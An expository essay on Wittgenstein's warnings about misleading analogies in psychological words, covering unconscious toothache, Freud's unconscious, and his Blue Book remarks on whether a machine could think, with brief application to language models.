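# Wittgenstein's warning about psychological words applied to machines

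## What Wittgenstein meant by a misleading analogy

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge and wrote mainly about logic, language and the mind. In his later work he warned repeatedly about psychological words, the ordinary words for people's mental lives and abilities, such as "think", "know", "understand", "remember" and "pain". He thought a sentence containing such a word could be correct and still mislead people, because it has the same form as sentences about quite different matters, and people are tempted to suppose that the same kind of thing is going on. Nearly all his examples concern human beings. People now use the same words about computers, particularly language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Wittgenstein wrote very little about machines, so it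 is mostly later writers who have applied his warning to this use of the words.

### His life and writings

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2002), readers usually divide Wittgenstein's thought into an early and a later stage. The early stage produced the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), a single theory of logic, language and the structure of the world. He then left philosophy, and when he returned some ten years later, he found his theory badly flawed. According to Schroeder's *Wittgenstein and His Legacy* (2018), he came to think that philosophy should clear up the confusions people fall into when they misunderstand their own concepts, rather than produce theories.

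The *Tractatus* was the only philosophical book Wittgenstein published. He left about 18,000 unpublished pages (Erbacher, 2015), so his later philosophy reached readers largely through editors, and some parts are a good deal more finished than others. The Big Typescript of 1933 already contains the complaint that "misleading analogies" lead people on in philosophy. In *A misleading parallel*, Majetschak (2021) finds the thought even earlier, in a manuscript of 1930–31 where Wittgenstein calls false analogies the real philosophical disease. Wittgenstein states it most plainly in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. The *Brown Book*, dictated the following year, opens with Saint Augustine's account of learning to speak by learning the names of things.

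By 1945 Wittgenstein had largely finished the *Philosophical Investigations*, the main work of his later period. It was published on 1 May 1953, two years after his death (Perissinotto and Valeri, *The Philosophical Investigations and Its Seventieth Anniversary*, 2024). From 1946 to 1951 he wrote many more remarks on psychological words, later published as *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* and *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology*. The first editors of the *Investigations* printed a selection of these remarks as Part II of the book. P. M. S. Hacker and Joachim Schulte, who edited the fourth edition (2009), separated it from the book under the title *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment* and advise readers to treat it as work in progress.

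### Grammar, language-game, family resemblance, criterion

Wittgenstein uses "grammar" to mean the rules and practices that fix how people use an expression and what it makes sense to say with it. A sentence can be well formed on the surface while its grammar in this sense is still unsettled. In *Philosophers and Other Conjurers* (Raven Magazine), Alexander George discusses one of Wittgenstein's examples, "It is five o'clock on the Sun". The words are familiar, but we would need a rule for telling the time on the Sun, and nobody has laid one down. The need for a rule is easy to miss because the sentence looks so much like "It is five o'clock in Manhattan".

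A language-game is a simple practice of using words, which Wittgenstein describes to show how the use of words is connected with what people do. In the *Blue Book*, a shopper hands a grocer a slip reading "six apples". The grocer matches the word "apple" against the labels on his shelves, then counts to six, putting one apple in a bag at each number. This is a complete use of words, and nothing about it seems mysterious.

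Family resemblance is Wittgenstein's answer to the idea that everything a word covers must share a feature. He compares games to the members of a family. Some members have the same nose, others the same eyebrows or walk, and these likenesses overlap without any one of them being shared by all.

A criterion is something that, by the meaning of a word, counts as a ground for applying it; a symptom is something that experience has shown to accompany the criterion. Suppose medicine defines "angina" as a throat inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is then the criterion of angina. A sore, inflamed throat is a symptom, and the claim that people with inflamed throats have angina is a hypothesis. Wittgenstein adds that doctors often use the name of a disease without deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and that this need not cause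 harm.

The criteria for pain are less strict than the bacillus example suggests. Groaning and holding the sore place are criteria of pain, as Schroeder explains the term, because they are part of what people learn when they learn the word. People can fake both, so a criterion in this sense falls short of proof, though the meaning of the word makes it good evidence.

### How an analogy misleads

Augustine's puzzle about time shows how an analogy can mislead in a case that has nothing to do with the mind. Augustine asked how anyone can measure time, since the past has gone, the future has not arrived, and the present has no length. Wittgenstein thought Augustine had in mind measuring a distance, such as the distance between two marks on a moving band of which he can see only a small strip. Because the word "measure" is the same, Augustine expects that measuring a time, like measuring a length,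 requires the whole stretch to be laid out at once. A stretch of time can't be laid out like this, so he thinks there is something mysterious about time. The way out of the puzzle is to compare how people use "measure" for bands with how they use it for hours.

A misleading analogy generally arises when two expressions have the same surface form and people expect their uses to match as well. They try, in Wittgenstein's phrase, to "make the analogy hold throughout". Where the uses differ, something seems to be missing, so people look for an object or a process to fill the gap. Nouns are especially likely to prompt this search. The question "What is meaning?" makes people feel they ought to be able to point to something, though they can find nothing to point to.

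The shortest illustration for psychological words is Wittgenstein's 1948 remark, quoted by Majetschak, that the verb "believe" conjugates like the verb "beat" (*Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* II, §635). "I beat the stone" reports something that happens at a certain place and then stops. "I believe in freedom of the will" has the same grammatical form, so it also seems to report something that happens, and since nobody can see it, people suppose that it happens inside the person. In another remark, quoted in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox*, Wittgenstein asks readers to find it remarkable that "believe", "wish" and "will" take all the inflexions of "cut", "chew" and "run".

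Majetschak supports the point by asking when such a belief begins and ends, and whether it has a location. The questions about time are less absurd than he makes them sound. People say that someone came round to an opinion last spring, and in §573 of the *Investigations* Wittgenstein lists "when did he reach this opinion?" among the questions worth asking. But people answer it from what the person said and did around that time, without needing to have observed an inner event. To that extent, the contrast with beating holds.

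"I expect him" and "I shoot him" are a similar pair. Nobody can shoot a man who isn't there, so it seems puzzling that anyone can expect something that is not the case. To supply the missing object, philosophers have said that we expect a sort of shadow of the fact, which they call a "proposition" or the "sense" of a sentence. Wittgenstein replies that this only postpones the question, since it is no clearer how a fact that does not exist could have a shadow. He suggests comparing expecting with looking for someone instead. We can look for a thief who does not exist, though we cannot hang him, and expecting is in this respect more like looking for him.

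The verbs "to say" and "to mean" suggest two activities happening at once, one audible and one silent. To test this, Wittgenstein asks what happens when a person says "I should be delighted to see you" and means it. Usually a tone of voice or a look accompanies the words, the way a tune accompanies the words of a song without being a second text that could be written out underneath. He grants that a second, silent process can occur, as when someone habitually accompanies every English sentence with a German one spoken inwardly, or, similarly, when an actor speaks an aside on stage, but he thinks these cases are nothing like the usual one.

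### Where thinking takes place

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein considers where thinking happens. He starts by describing thinking as essentially operating with signs. The hand does this when someone thinks by writing, and the mouth and larynx do it when someone thinks by speaking. When someone thinks by imagining words or pictures, there is no such agent to name. One can say that the mind does it, but then the mind is an "agent" in a different sense. By the same reasoning, one has a right to say that thinking takes place on paper or in the mouth.

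Most people would say that thinking takes place in the head, and Wittgenstein asks why. Part of his answer is that we use the word "thinking" alongside words for bodily activities, such as "writing" and "speaking", so we look for another activity, different from these but analogous to them, that "thinking" names. An argument then seems to show that a thought must have a place of its own. An English and a French sentence can express the same thought, so the thought is neither sentence, and since the sentences are somewhere, we look for a place where the thought is. Wittgenstein compares this to knowing where the wooden kings of various chess sets are and still asking where the king in the rules of chess is.

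Wittgenstein allows that "thought takes place in our heads" has a sense if people give it one, and he sketches how they might. In one example, a man watches his own brain in a mirror while he thinks, and observes a train of words or images alongside the workings of his brain. If the two matched well enough for him to find the thoughts by looking at the brain, the experiment would give "in the head" a definite meaning. Likewise, if touching points in the brain with a probe blotted out particular parts of what a person sees, that person might answer "Where do you see the book?" with "three inches behind my left eye".

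The word "real" causes the confusion when someone says that the *real* place of thought is the head. Then it seems that only one of paper, mouth and head can be the place of thought, although "place of thinking" had a different use in each case.

Wittgenstein need not dispute that a person can go on thinking without a sheet of paper but not without a brain. One may object that this makes the brain, rather than the paper, the real place of thought. But the brain's role here is causal, and he says in the same pages that causal questions about the mind belong to natural science and its methods. He is concerned with a puzzlement that would remain after those questions were answered, which he calls "a muddle felt as a problem".

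### Processes, states and the comparison with physics

In §308 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what gives rise to the philosophical problems about mental processes and states and about behaviourism, the view that talk of the mind is really talk of behaviour. He traces them to harmless-sounding words and a first step that nobody notices. People speak of mental processes and states and leave their nature open, thinking that they may find out more one day. But they already have a definite idea of what it is to get to know a process better, presumably from processes that one can watch and take apart, and this idea commits them to looking at the mind in the same way. Wittgenstein compares this to a conjuring trick in which the audience took the decisive movement for an innocent one.

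In George's account of the comparison, the conjurer's trick depends on a decisive move that the audience must not notice, but in philosophy the performer and the audience are the same person. In Raven Magazine, he gives the example of someone who models the question "How can I know what is in his mind?" on "How can I know what is in his closet?" A closet may be hard to get into because it is locked or has a dog in front of it, and the mind then seems like a closet that is impossible to get into. The person overlooks that "impossible", used this way, removes everything that gave sense to talk of getting in and looking.

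An example in the *Blue Book* helps show what a "process" of this kind might be. A spends the time from four until half past four expecting B for tea. He looks at his diary, gets out two cups, wonders whether B smokes, and grows impatient towards half past four. Together, these things make up his expecting B. No single process has to continue throughout the half hour, and he might expect someone on another afternoon without any of these things happening.

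Majetschak takes such passages to show that psychological words mostly do not refer to processes or states at all. The *Investigations* is milder. In §572 Wittgenstein says that expecting is, grammatically, a state, and so are hoping, knowing and being able to do something. To understand what "state" means here, one has to ask what counts as a criterion for being in it, and he notes that hardness and weight are states too. If someone asks what an opinion is a state *of*, the correct answer is Mr N.N., the man who has it, though Wittgenstein adds that one should not expect to learn much from that answer. So we can still call these things states, provided we do not picture something going on in a hidden place.

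In §571, Wittgenstein calls it misleading to say that psychology studies mental processes as physics studies physical ones, a parallel that builds on the same picture. The physicist sees, hears and thinks about physical phenomena and reports on them, while the psychologist observes what a subject says and does. Seeing, hearing and thinking are therefore not the subject matter of psychology in the same sense that moving bodies are the subject matter of physics.

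One could object to this reason that physicists do not see electrons either, but infer them from the traces they leave, so a psychologist should be able to infer thoughts from behaviour. The distinction between criterion and symptom supplies an answer, though Wittgenstein does not spell it out at this point. Physicists had to discover by experience which traces go with which particles, whereas nobody first observed pain by itself and then found that groans accompany it. Groaning helps to fix what "pain" means. The short remark in §580 that an "inner process" needs outward criteria may be read in this way.

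Near the end of the *Fragment*, Wittgenstein finds in psychology "experimental methods and conceptual confusion", with methods that do not address its problems. Wilhelm Wundt and Gustav Theodor Fechner had founded the first institute of experimental psychology at Leipzig in 1879, so the discipline was about seventy years old, but Wittgenstein refused to blame its condition on its youth. Majetschak reads him as holding that psychologists assumed, before any investigation, that mental phenomena are structured like physical processes. On this reading, experiments cannot in principle solve the problems that then trouble psychologists.

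That fits the problems that arise from the confusion, but it is harder to extend to everything psychologists study. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein allows that someone might build a model of the mind to explain how it works, and says that any problems this raised would be psychological ones for natural science to solve. He wrote that some fifteen years earlier, and his view may have hardened since. Still, the safer reading is that experiments can answer some questions about the mind, but perhaps not "what kind of process is believing?"

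### Why this is not a denial of mental life

Wittgenstein did not mean to deny mental processes ("And naturally we don't want to deny them", he writes in §308), though readers have often taken all this to mean that there is nothing but behaviour. He anticipated the charge in §307, where an imagined critic asks whether he isn't a behaviourist in disguise. In §308 he explains how this impression arises. People first picture an unknown process in an unexplored medium. When the picture breaks down, anyone who rejects it seems to be rejecting the mind too.

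Wittgenstein gives his positive argument in §§304–306. He says that no difference could be greater than the one between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it. He also says that if I report that the mental process of remembering has just taken place in me, I mean nothing more than that I have just remembered. To deny the process would be to deny that anyone ever remembers anything, which is absurd. He does deny that the picture of an inner process gives the right idea of how people use the word "remember".

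According to Schroeder, Wittgenstein objects to dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are two separate things, because it makes the mental too similar to the physical, not too different as one might expect. Dualists treat thoughts and feelings as objects much like chairs and tables, but kept in a private room to which only one person has the key. Schroeder calls this the inner-object model.

Majetschak offers further evidence that Wittgenstein was not trying to reduce the mind to something else. In remarks of the late 1940s, Wittgenstein thought it perfectly possible that nothing in the nervous system corresponds to a particular thought or memory. This is a bold claim about the brain, and evidence could count against it, but the argument of §306 does not depend on it. Majetschak also fairly complains that Wittgenstein never says what mental phenomena positively are, and finds the reasons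 for this obscure. A possible reason is that anyone who asks "What are they, then?" is again looking for a thing that corresponds to a noun.

### When an analogy counts as misleading

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein admits that the idea of a misleading analogy has no sharp boundary. In most cases, he says, nobody can show the exact point at which an analogy begins to mislead. Expressions modelled on others can also be extremely useful because they bring out likenesses between cases that may be far apart.

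Wittgenstein's example of a useful analogy comes from mathematics. We can say that a straight line either crosses a circle or misses it. Mathematicians can also say that the line always crosses the circle, sometimes at real points and sometimes at complex ones (points whose coordinates involve the square root of minus one). Both descriptions are correct. The first stresses the difference between crossing and missing, while the second plays it down, and a person may have good practical reasons for using either. He says the same of new uses of psychological words, such as "unconscious toothache", his term for a bad tooth that does not hurt.

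The admission rules out one version of the warning. Nobody can condemn a sentence merely because its form comes from somewhere else, since that would also condemn a great deal of sound science and mathematics. On Wittgenstein's account, people are misled when they would not talk as they do if they were aware of a certain difference in grammar, or of another way of putting things. A critic who says that people are misled therefore has to say which difference they have missed, and show that they have missed it from the questions they ask or the conclusions they draw. This is easy to show in Augustine's case, because his puzzle consists almost entirely of such questions and conclusions.

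The test may not satisfy a stubborn critic. If a speaker hears about the difference, understands it and goes on talking as before, then by this test he was not misled, but the critic can always answer that he still is. The test also doesn't protect listeners, since a specialist who knows exactly what she means by a word may still mislead people who know only its ordinary use.

### From things to minds, and from people to machines

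The analogies about the mind described so far start from the physical world. People model believing on beating and the mind on the closet. In each case they understand the physical expression well enough but carry too much of it over. Wittgenstein wrote about analogies in this direction for almost twenty years.

When people say that a program remembers or knows, they take human beings as the model and apply the word to a new kind of case. The danger of this extended use is that people will expect the rest of the word's human grammar to apply too. Wittgenstein wrote far less about this. He mentions the question "Could a machine think?" in the *Blue Book*, but chiefly to voice the objection that thinking is a private event in consciousness, and he puts the question off.

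The kind of analogy that Wittgenstein thought misleads us about the mind could also mislead us about machines. It requires only two uses of a word and a difference between them that somebody overlooks. Neither use has to concern the mind, as Augustine's puzzle about measuring time shows. The two errors can also combine. Someone who already pictures thinking as a hidden process in the head will take the question about machines to be whether the same hidden process occurs in them. But Augustine was really puzzled and said so, while a critic of psychological words for machines first has to find people whom the words have misled, and some who use the words deny that there are any.

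## Unconscious toothache, a correct new use that still misleads

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein notes that people sometimes feel afraid without being afraid of anything in particular. He imagines someone who proposes always to say instead "I am afraid of something, but I don't know of what". He has no objection, except that this uses "know" in a queer way. If the person later says "Now I know what I was afraid of", Wittgenstein allows us to say either that the fear had an object all along or that it had none at first. He then invents a case about toothache to show what the choice between these descriptions amounts to.

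### A bad tooth that does not hurt

Some decayed teeth ache and others don't. Wittgenstein supposes that people find it practical to call painless decay "unconscious toothache" and to say that the owner of the tooth has toothache but doesn't know it. He finds nothing wrong with this new terminology. It distinguishes bad teeth that hurt from bad teeth that don't, and he asks what more anyone could want from a notation. Anyone can also retranslate it into words that don't depend on the new use. For example, "Smith has unconscious toothache in a lower molar" becomes "Smith has a decayed lower molar that doesn't hurt".

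The new use does change how "know" is used, however. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge colleague who attended Wittgenstein's lectures in the early 1930s, reports in *Wittgenstein's Lectures in 1930-33* (1955) that Wittgenstein thought the question "How do you know that you have toothache?" was nonsensical. He rejected the answer "Because I feel it" because feeling a toothache is the same as having one, and "By inspection" because it suggests that a person could look to see whether he has one. He also thought it absurd to say "I don't know whether I have toothache", though "I don't know whether he has toothache" made sense.

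With the new phrase, Smith can wonder whether he has unconscious toothache, go to the dentist, and learn that he has probably had it for a year. He can also be wrong about it, and he has no better access to his own unconscious toothache than to his neighbour's.

Later in the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein considers a philosopher who says "I must always know when I have pain". He thinks this merely makes the word "know" redundant, so that "I know that I have pain" means the same as "I have pain". But he allows that people could specify what experience would show that a man has a pain he doesn't know about. They could then say, rightly or wrongly, that nobody has ever had such a pain. That would be a testable factual claim, whereas the philosopher's "must" expresses a rule for using the word "know".

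### Two opposite mistakes

Wittgenstein says that the phrase "unconscious toothache", although correct, calls up pictures and analogies that make it hard for people to keep to their own convention. Some will think that someone has made a stupendous, bewildering discovery. Others will be puzzled, ask how unconscious toothache is possible, and be tempted to deny that it is. Wittgenstein imagines a scientist telling such a doubter that it is a proved fact, in the manner of a man destroying a common prejudice. The scientist argues that since there are other things you don't know of, there can also be toothache you don't know of. The doubter isn't satisfied, but doesn't know what to answer.

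The scientist's argument is persuasive because it works for many things, but it fails for toothache in the ordinary sense. A coin in the lining of a coat is the same whether or not its owner knows about it, and so is decay in a tooth, which is why a dentist can find it. An ordinary toothache does not continue unchanged once it stops hurting. Both men have returned to the ordinary use of "toothache" without noticing. The scientist thinks he has found ordinary toothaches that nobody feels. The doubter rightly finds this unintelligible, but he then thinks he must dispute the dentist's findings, although the two men do not disagree about the state of any tooth.

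The example is deliberately odd, and people can easily tell decay from pain, so they probably wouldn't stay confused for long. Someone who was confused might ask how severe Smith's unconscious toothache is, pity him for a year of suffering, or give him a painkiller. These responses make sense with an ordinary toothache but are pointless here. Wittgenstein does not list such signs himself, but they are the sort of evidence his account of misleading analogies needs, since anyone who kept the difference in use in mind would not respond in these ways.

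### Questions to ask about a new use

Wittgenstein suggests clearing the matter up by comparing how people use "unconscious" and "know" in this case with how they use them in others. His discussion contains three questions we can ask about any extended use of a psychological word.

- **What do people call "finding out" here?** This can seem beside the point if we want to know what "know" means. Wittgenstein thinks it is part of the meaning, just as it is part of the grammar of "chair" that we call a certain thing "sitting on a chair". Finding out about unconscious toothache is what the dentist does with a mirror and a probe.
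- **Can we retranslate the sentence?** With the toothache we can, and nothing is lost.
- **How far does the analogy go?** The painless tooth is like the aching one in its decay and in needing treatment. But it doesn't hurt, so Smith has no reason to complain, hold his cheek or lie awake.

Wittgenstein allows the phrase "unconscious toothache" because it can be retranslated into ordinary language, but this doesn't show that a phrase is safe. The toothache sentence is easy to retranslate and still misleads people, because they don't stop to do it. He also recommends inventing new notations to break the spell of the usual ones, and "painless decay" would work here.

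### The water diviner

Sometimes a speaker has no convention to offer, at least at first. Earlier in the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein gives the example of a water diviner who says he feels in his hands that there is water three feet under the ground. Wittgenstein would like to reply that he doesn't know what this means. The diviner objects that Wittgenstein surely does, since he knows what "three feet under the ground" and "I feel" mean. Wittgenstein answers that he knows what the words mean in certain contexts. He understands "three feet under the ground" when someone has measured the depth, judges it by eye, or expects to strike water by digging that far. But nobody has yet explained to him how to use the words for a feeling in the hands. The diviner's sentence is in the same position as "It is five o'clock on the Sun".

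We can understand a new combination of familiar words without being taught it, as Wittgenstein says elsewhere in the book about "I eat a chair". Presumably we can work out what it would be to eat a chair from what we already know about eating, whereas knowing about feet and about feelings in the hands doesn't let us work out which feeling goes with which depth. He compares this case to that of people who have estimated lengths by eye but have never spanned a length with their hands. They could not estimate in inches by spanning until something connected the feel of it with measuring by a ruler.

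The diviner could supply this connection. He might have learnt to estimate depths by digging whenever he had a certain feeling and seeing how far down the water was, which Wittgenstein says would have removed the difficulty. Or he might say that he never learnt to do this, but that the words "three feet" spring to mind when he feels a certain tension in his hands. Wittgenstein calls this a perfectly good explanation too. The diviner's sentence then has exactly as much meaning as the explanation gives it, and if the words always match the real depth, they will be very useful to anyone looking for water.

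We would not learn from a long run of successes what the diviner means by "feeling" the depth. We would learn that the words that come to him are a reliable sign of how deep the water is. Nothing in his explanation implies that he perceives the water through the soil, as other people see a pond. His listeners might overlook this and conclude that he does, because he talks about feeling the depth in the same form of words that other people use for things they have learnt to judge.

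### Freud's unconscious thoughts

Wittgenstein says that psychoanalysts speak of unconscious thoughts and acts of will in just the same sense as his imagined dentists speak of unconscious toothache. In earlier lectures, according to Moore, he granted that Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, had discovered phenomena and connections not known before. But Freud talked as if he had found unconscious hatreds in the human mind, and Wittgenstein thought this very misleading, because it makes people think that a hatred someone doesn't feel is like a chair nobody sees. He said that the two differ in grammar as "artificial flower" differs from "blue flower", since a blue flower is a flower, whereas an artificial one may be only paper or silk.

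Wittgenstein makes a similar remark in his 1932–33 lectures, according to Alice Ambrose's notes, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces. He says that it is a muddle to call unconscious thoughts a different kind of thought on the model of "a different kind of chair", and that "thought" is used differently when "conscious" or "unconscious" comes before it.

Late in the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein criticises both sides of the actual dispute over unconscious thoughts, who had made the same two mistakes as in the toothache example. People who were revolted by the idea of unconscious thoughts did not see that they were objecting to a description, and not to the newly discovered psychological reactions. They could have said that they wished to reserve the word "thought" for conscious thoughts. Instead they said that there can only be conscious thoughts, which sounds like a claim about what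 the mind contains. Wittgenstein adds that if they won't talk of "unconscious thought", they should also give up "conscious thought", presumably because the adjective would no longer distinguish anything. The psychoanalysts were misled by their own way of talking into thinking they had "discovered conscious thoughts which were unconscious".

Wittgenstein now thinks we can choose whether to say that "thought" has one sense or two here. He compares the word to a hammer. If someone drives in a nail and then knocks a peg into a hole, we can say that he has used the hammer in two ways or in only one. Whether the English word "cleave" means joining as well as splitting is a question of fact. But whether the Latin *altus*, which stands for both "high" and "deep", has one use or two depends on how we choose to describe it, and he thinks "thought" is like *altus*. This is hard to reconcile with his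 flat statement in the lectures a year or so earlier. It also means that a critic achieves little by saying that a word now has a different sense, since he still has to describe the differences.

The comparison with toothache is not very close. People spoke of a man who despises someone without knowing it long before psychoanalysis. Wittgenstein also discusses this case, and says we can equally well describe the man as unintentionally behaving, for instance in his tone of voice, in a way that generally goes with despising someone. But tone of voice and behaviour already count as grounds for saying that a man despises someone, whereas a hole in his tooth was never a ground of that sort for saying that he is in pain. Speaking of unconscious contempt therefore departs much less from ordinary usage than speaking of unconscious toothache does, and the same is probably true of Freud's unconscious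 hatreds.

### Was Freud's term only a notation?

Wittgenstein seems to think that "unconscious" adds no more to Freud's theory than it does to the dentists' talk of toothache, so psychoanalysts could drop the word and lose nothing. In the lectures hosted on the Marxists Internet Archive, he says that Freud's talk of the subconscious sounds like science but is "just a means of representation", and that Freud has not discovered new regions of the soul. Hoenisch's *Freud's Subconscious as a "Means of Representation"* quotes the philosopher Jacques Bouveresse, who takes Wittgenstein to suggest that the unconscious is a manner of speaking that could be dropped without challenging what Freud is really saying.

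Freud certainly thought the term was more than a notation, although *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis* (Freud, 1912) begins rather as if it were introducing one. It calls an idea unconscious if we are not aware of it but are ready to admit that it exists because of other proofs or signs. It then describes an experiment in which the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim hypnotised a person and ordered him to do something at a fixed time after waking, such as half an hour later. The person woke with no memory of the hypnosis, but at the set time he felt an impulse to carry out the order and did so without knowing why. Freud concludes that the order had been in the person's mind all along, and that it was both active and unconscious.

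Freud goes on to use "unconscious" to mean more than a lack of awareness. His work with neurotic patients had convinced him that some ideas stay out of consciousness however strong they are, because other forces in the mind keep them out. His evidence for these forces is the resistance patients show when an analyst tries to make them aware of such an idea. He calls ideas that can enter consciousness easily "preconscious" and reserves "unconscious" for the rest. By the end of the paper, he uses "the Unconscious" to name a system of mental activity with its own laws.

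Levine (1923), in *The Unconscious*, defended Freud's hypothesis as indispensable to psychology at the time. Freud may also have had a more general argument. Wakefield (2018), in *"Unconscious" as "Mental and Not Conscious"*, argues that Freud dealt separately with the philosophical question of whether unconscious mental states exist, and that repression, the forcing of ideas out of consciousness, is irrelevant to that question.

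We can test the claim by trying to retranslate Freud's description of the experiment. "He had an unconscious idea of the order" might become "He received an order, couldn't remember it, and carried it out when the time came". This keeps everything an onlooker could have seen but leaves out the claim that the idea persisted for half an hour and then helped cause the action. That claim explains something, and it could be false. Calling a decayed tooth an "unconscious toothache" adds no such claim. To this extent, the reply on Freud's behalf is right. Wittgenstein may not have wholly disagreed, since in the same lecture he calls the subconscious the hypothetical part of Freud's theory. Moore also records a more careful complaint, that Freud is constantly unclear about how much of what he offers is a hypothesis and how much is merely a good way of representing a fact.

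The reply does not show that whatever persisted was an idea in the way a conscious idea is. Freud himself says we have no means of guessing in what shape a latent idea exists. He considers the objection that all that persists is a physical disposition for the idea to come back, and answers that this begs the question by equating "mental" with "conscious". His answer is fair, but it doesn't show that we should call the persisting thing an idea. Later he compares unconscious and conscious activity to a photographic negative and the finished picture. We can hold a negative before anyone prints from it, so this comparison encourages people to imagine something very like the unseen chair.

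Some of Freud's opponents preferred to say that the mind can split, so that part of it forms a second consciousness cut off from the first. Freud called this an abuse of the word "conscious" and said nobody has a right to extend it to a consciousness that its owner isn't aware of. People who objected to the idea of unconscious thoughts could have said much the same about his use of "thought".

What counts as finding out also varies within psychoanalysis. In Bernheim's experiment, the physician knows what the order was because he gave it. According to Moore, Wittgenstein says that an analysis of why someone laughed at a joke succeeds only if the patient agrees with it. He concludes that the patient can be agreeing only to a reason for his laughter, because experiments have to establish a cause, whatever the patient thinks. Adding that the patient thought of the reason "subconsciously" tells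 us nothing about what was happening when he laughed.

This oversimplifies Freud's evidence, which in 1912 included symptoms and resistance as well as what patients accepted. Still, success with hypnosis does little to support a particular interpretation of a joke. Wittgenstein criticized Freud but did not reject him, and Harcourt notes in *Why Wittgenstein called himself a follower of Freud* that Wittgenstein described himself as Freud's disciple.

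### Acids, fish and the nature of toothache

A scientist could object that Wittgenstein makes it sound as if people extend words merely for convenience, when often they do it because they have found that the new cases share a nature with the old ones. "Acid" originally meant something sour. Chemists found that the familiar acids give up hydrogen ions, and now apply the word to substances such as stearic acid, a nearly tasteless wax. Biologists count seahorses as fish and exclude whales, which people called fish for centuries, because they learnt how these animals are built and breathe. A biologist who says that a whale isn't a fish doesn't think he is only recommending a way to use the word. Perhaps dentists could also discover the real nature of toothache, and find that some painless teeth have it.

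Wittgenstein would not accept the phrase "real nature of toothache" without some explanation. He says that people give words their meanings, so science cannot investigate what a word really means as if some power independent of us had settled it. But he also says that people are easily persuaded to redefine a word by what used to be a symptom, something they had only found to accompany the thing. Chemists more or less did this with acids when they discovered what sour substances had in common and then let this decide what to call an acid. He recognises real discoveries of this kind, such as finding that two substances with very different names hardly differ in composition. He objects that someone who says "the difference is simply that in one case we know and in the other we don't" sounds as though he has made such an analysis when he hasn't.

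A discovery can mislead people too. Wittgenstein mentions popular scientists who say that the floor isn't solid, because wood consists of tiny particles with much empty space between them. In the usual sense, a floor that isn't solid is a rotten one that someone might put a foot through. The particle theory was meant to explain why the floor is solid, so it can hardly show that the floor isn't.

But the chemists' decision was not arbitrary, and they did more than change the use of a word. Their definition lets them predict how an unfamiliar acid will react with a base, which they couldn't do from its taste. If we replace "acid" with "substance that gives up hydrogen ions", we still state a discovery. A claim that psychological words already apply literally to machines would need the same kind of support, from a feature that people and machines share and that lets us predict what we ordinarily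 use those words to predict.

Unconscious toothache doesn't have this support. If we call painless decay "toothache", we can predict that the tooth may get worse without a filling, but we could already predict that from calling it "decay". We can't predict that Smith will wince or ask for something to stop the pain, which is much of what people want to know when they hear that somebody has toothache. A painless decayed tooth and a painful one share a common cause of toothache, but that isn't enough to make both cases of toothache.

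The objection would be stronger if physiologists found that the nerves of some painless teeth behave exactly like those of aching ones, and that the owners had been too absorbed in something else to notice. Many people would then say that these teeth had been hurting all along. Wittgenstein allows this in the *Blue Book*, since people can fix criteria for unconscious pain, and there would be good reasons to fix them this way. But we would still want to know whether the owners had suffered in the meantime, and the fact that we now call it pain wouldn't by itself settle that.

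## Think, and the question whether a machine could do it

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein puts off the question "Could a machine think?" and offers a similar one for comparison, "Can a machine have toothache?"

### Toothache, gases and the number 3

Most people will reply that a machine can't have toothache, and Wittgenstein asks what they mean by "can't". When we say that an iron nail can't scratch glass, we could just as well say that experience teaches that it doesn't. But the impossibility of a machine having toothache, he says, is logical. It depends on how we use the words "machine" and "toothache", so people are sure of it without having examined any machines.

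He returns to the question later in the book, in discussing the view that mental phenomena emerge once animals' bodies have become complex enough. He sees some obvious truth in this, since an amoeba doesn't speak, write or discuss things and we do. But the view also raises the question whether a machine could think, and he says that the trouble here isn't really that we don't yet know of a machine that could do the job. A hundred years earlier, someone might have asked "Can a machine liquefy a gas?" Nobody liquefied oxygen until 1877, but a chemist in 1833 who lacked the apparatus already knew that success would mean having some liquid oxygen in a vessel.

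Wittgenstein says that the sentence "A machine thinks" "seems somehow nonsensical". He compares it to asking whether the number 3 has a colour, and then wondering what colour it could be, since it obviously has none of the colours known to us. No apparatus would help us find out, because nobody has said what finding the colour of a number would be.

So Wittgenstein's remark doesn't depend on how little the machines of 1933 could do, and how well later machines perform isn't evidence for or against it.

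### Why he wrote "seems"

Someone who calls a thing impossible usually understands what it would be. An engineer can say exactly what a perpetual motion machine would do, and so can explain why nobody will build one. A nonsensical sentence describes nothing that we could rule out, but people can sometimes make it meaningful by giving it a use, as they could with "It is five o'clock on the Sun". Wittgenstein says only that the sentence about the machine *seems* nonsensical.

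His next sentence explains where the impression comes from. Looked at in one way, personal experience is the basis of everything we can sensibly say about physical and chemical processes, not a product of them. Anyone who looks at it this way will find the idea of a machine that produces experiences absurd. But Wittgenstein doesn't recommend this view. He goes on to say that it makes all our knowledge seem merely subjective, that our language is tempting us to draw some misleading analogy, and that we should be reminded of the popular scientist who seemed to have shown that floors aren't solid. So "A machine thinks" seems nonsensical at least partly because of a picture that he wants to free us from. Commentators who quote only the comparison with the number 3 make him sound more certain than he was.

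A few pages later he shows how such an impression can disappear, using the example of feeling pain in another person's body, which seems impossible. Wittgenstein imagines having a pain which, with his eyes closed, he would call a pain in his left hand. Someone asks him to touch the painful spot, and when he looks he finds that he is touching his neighbour's hand. Once he has described what would count as feeling pain in another person's body, it makes sense to say that someone does, although this doesn't normally happen. He doesn't describe a similar case for a thinking machine, but he doesn't show that nobody could.

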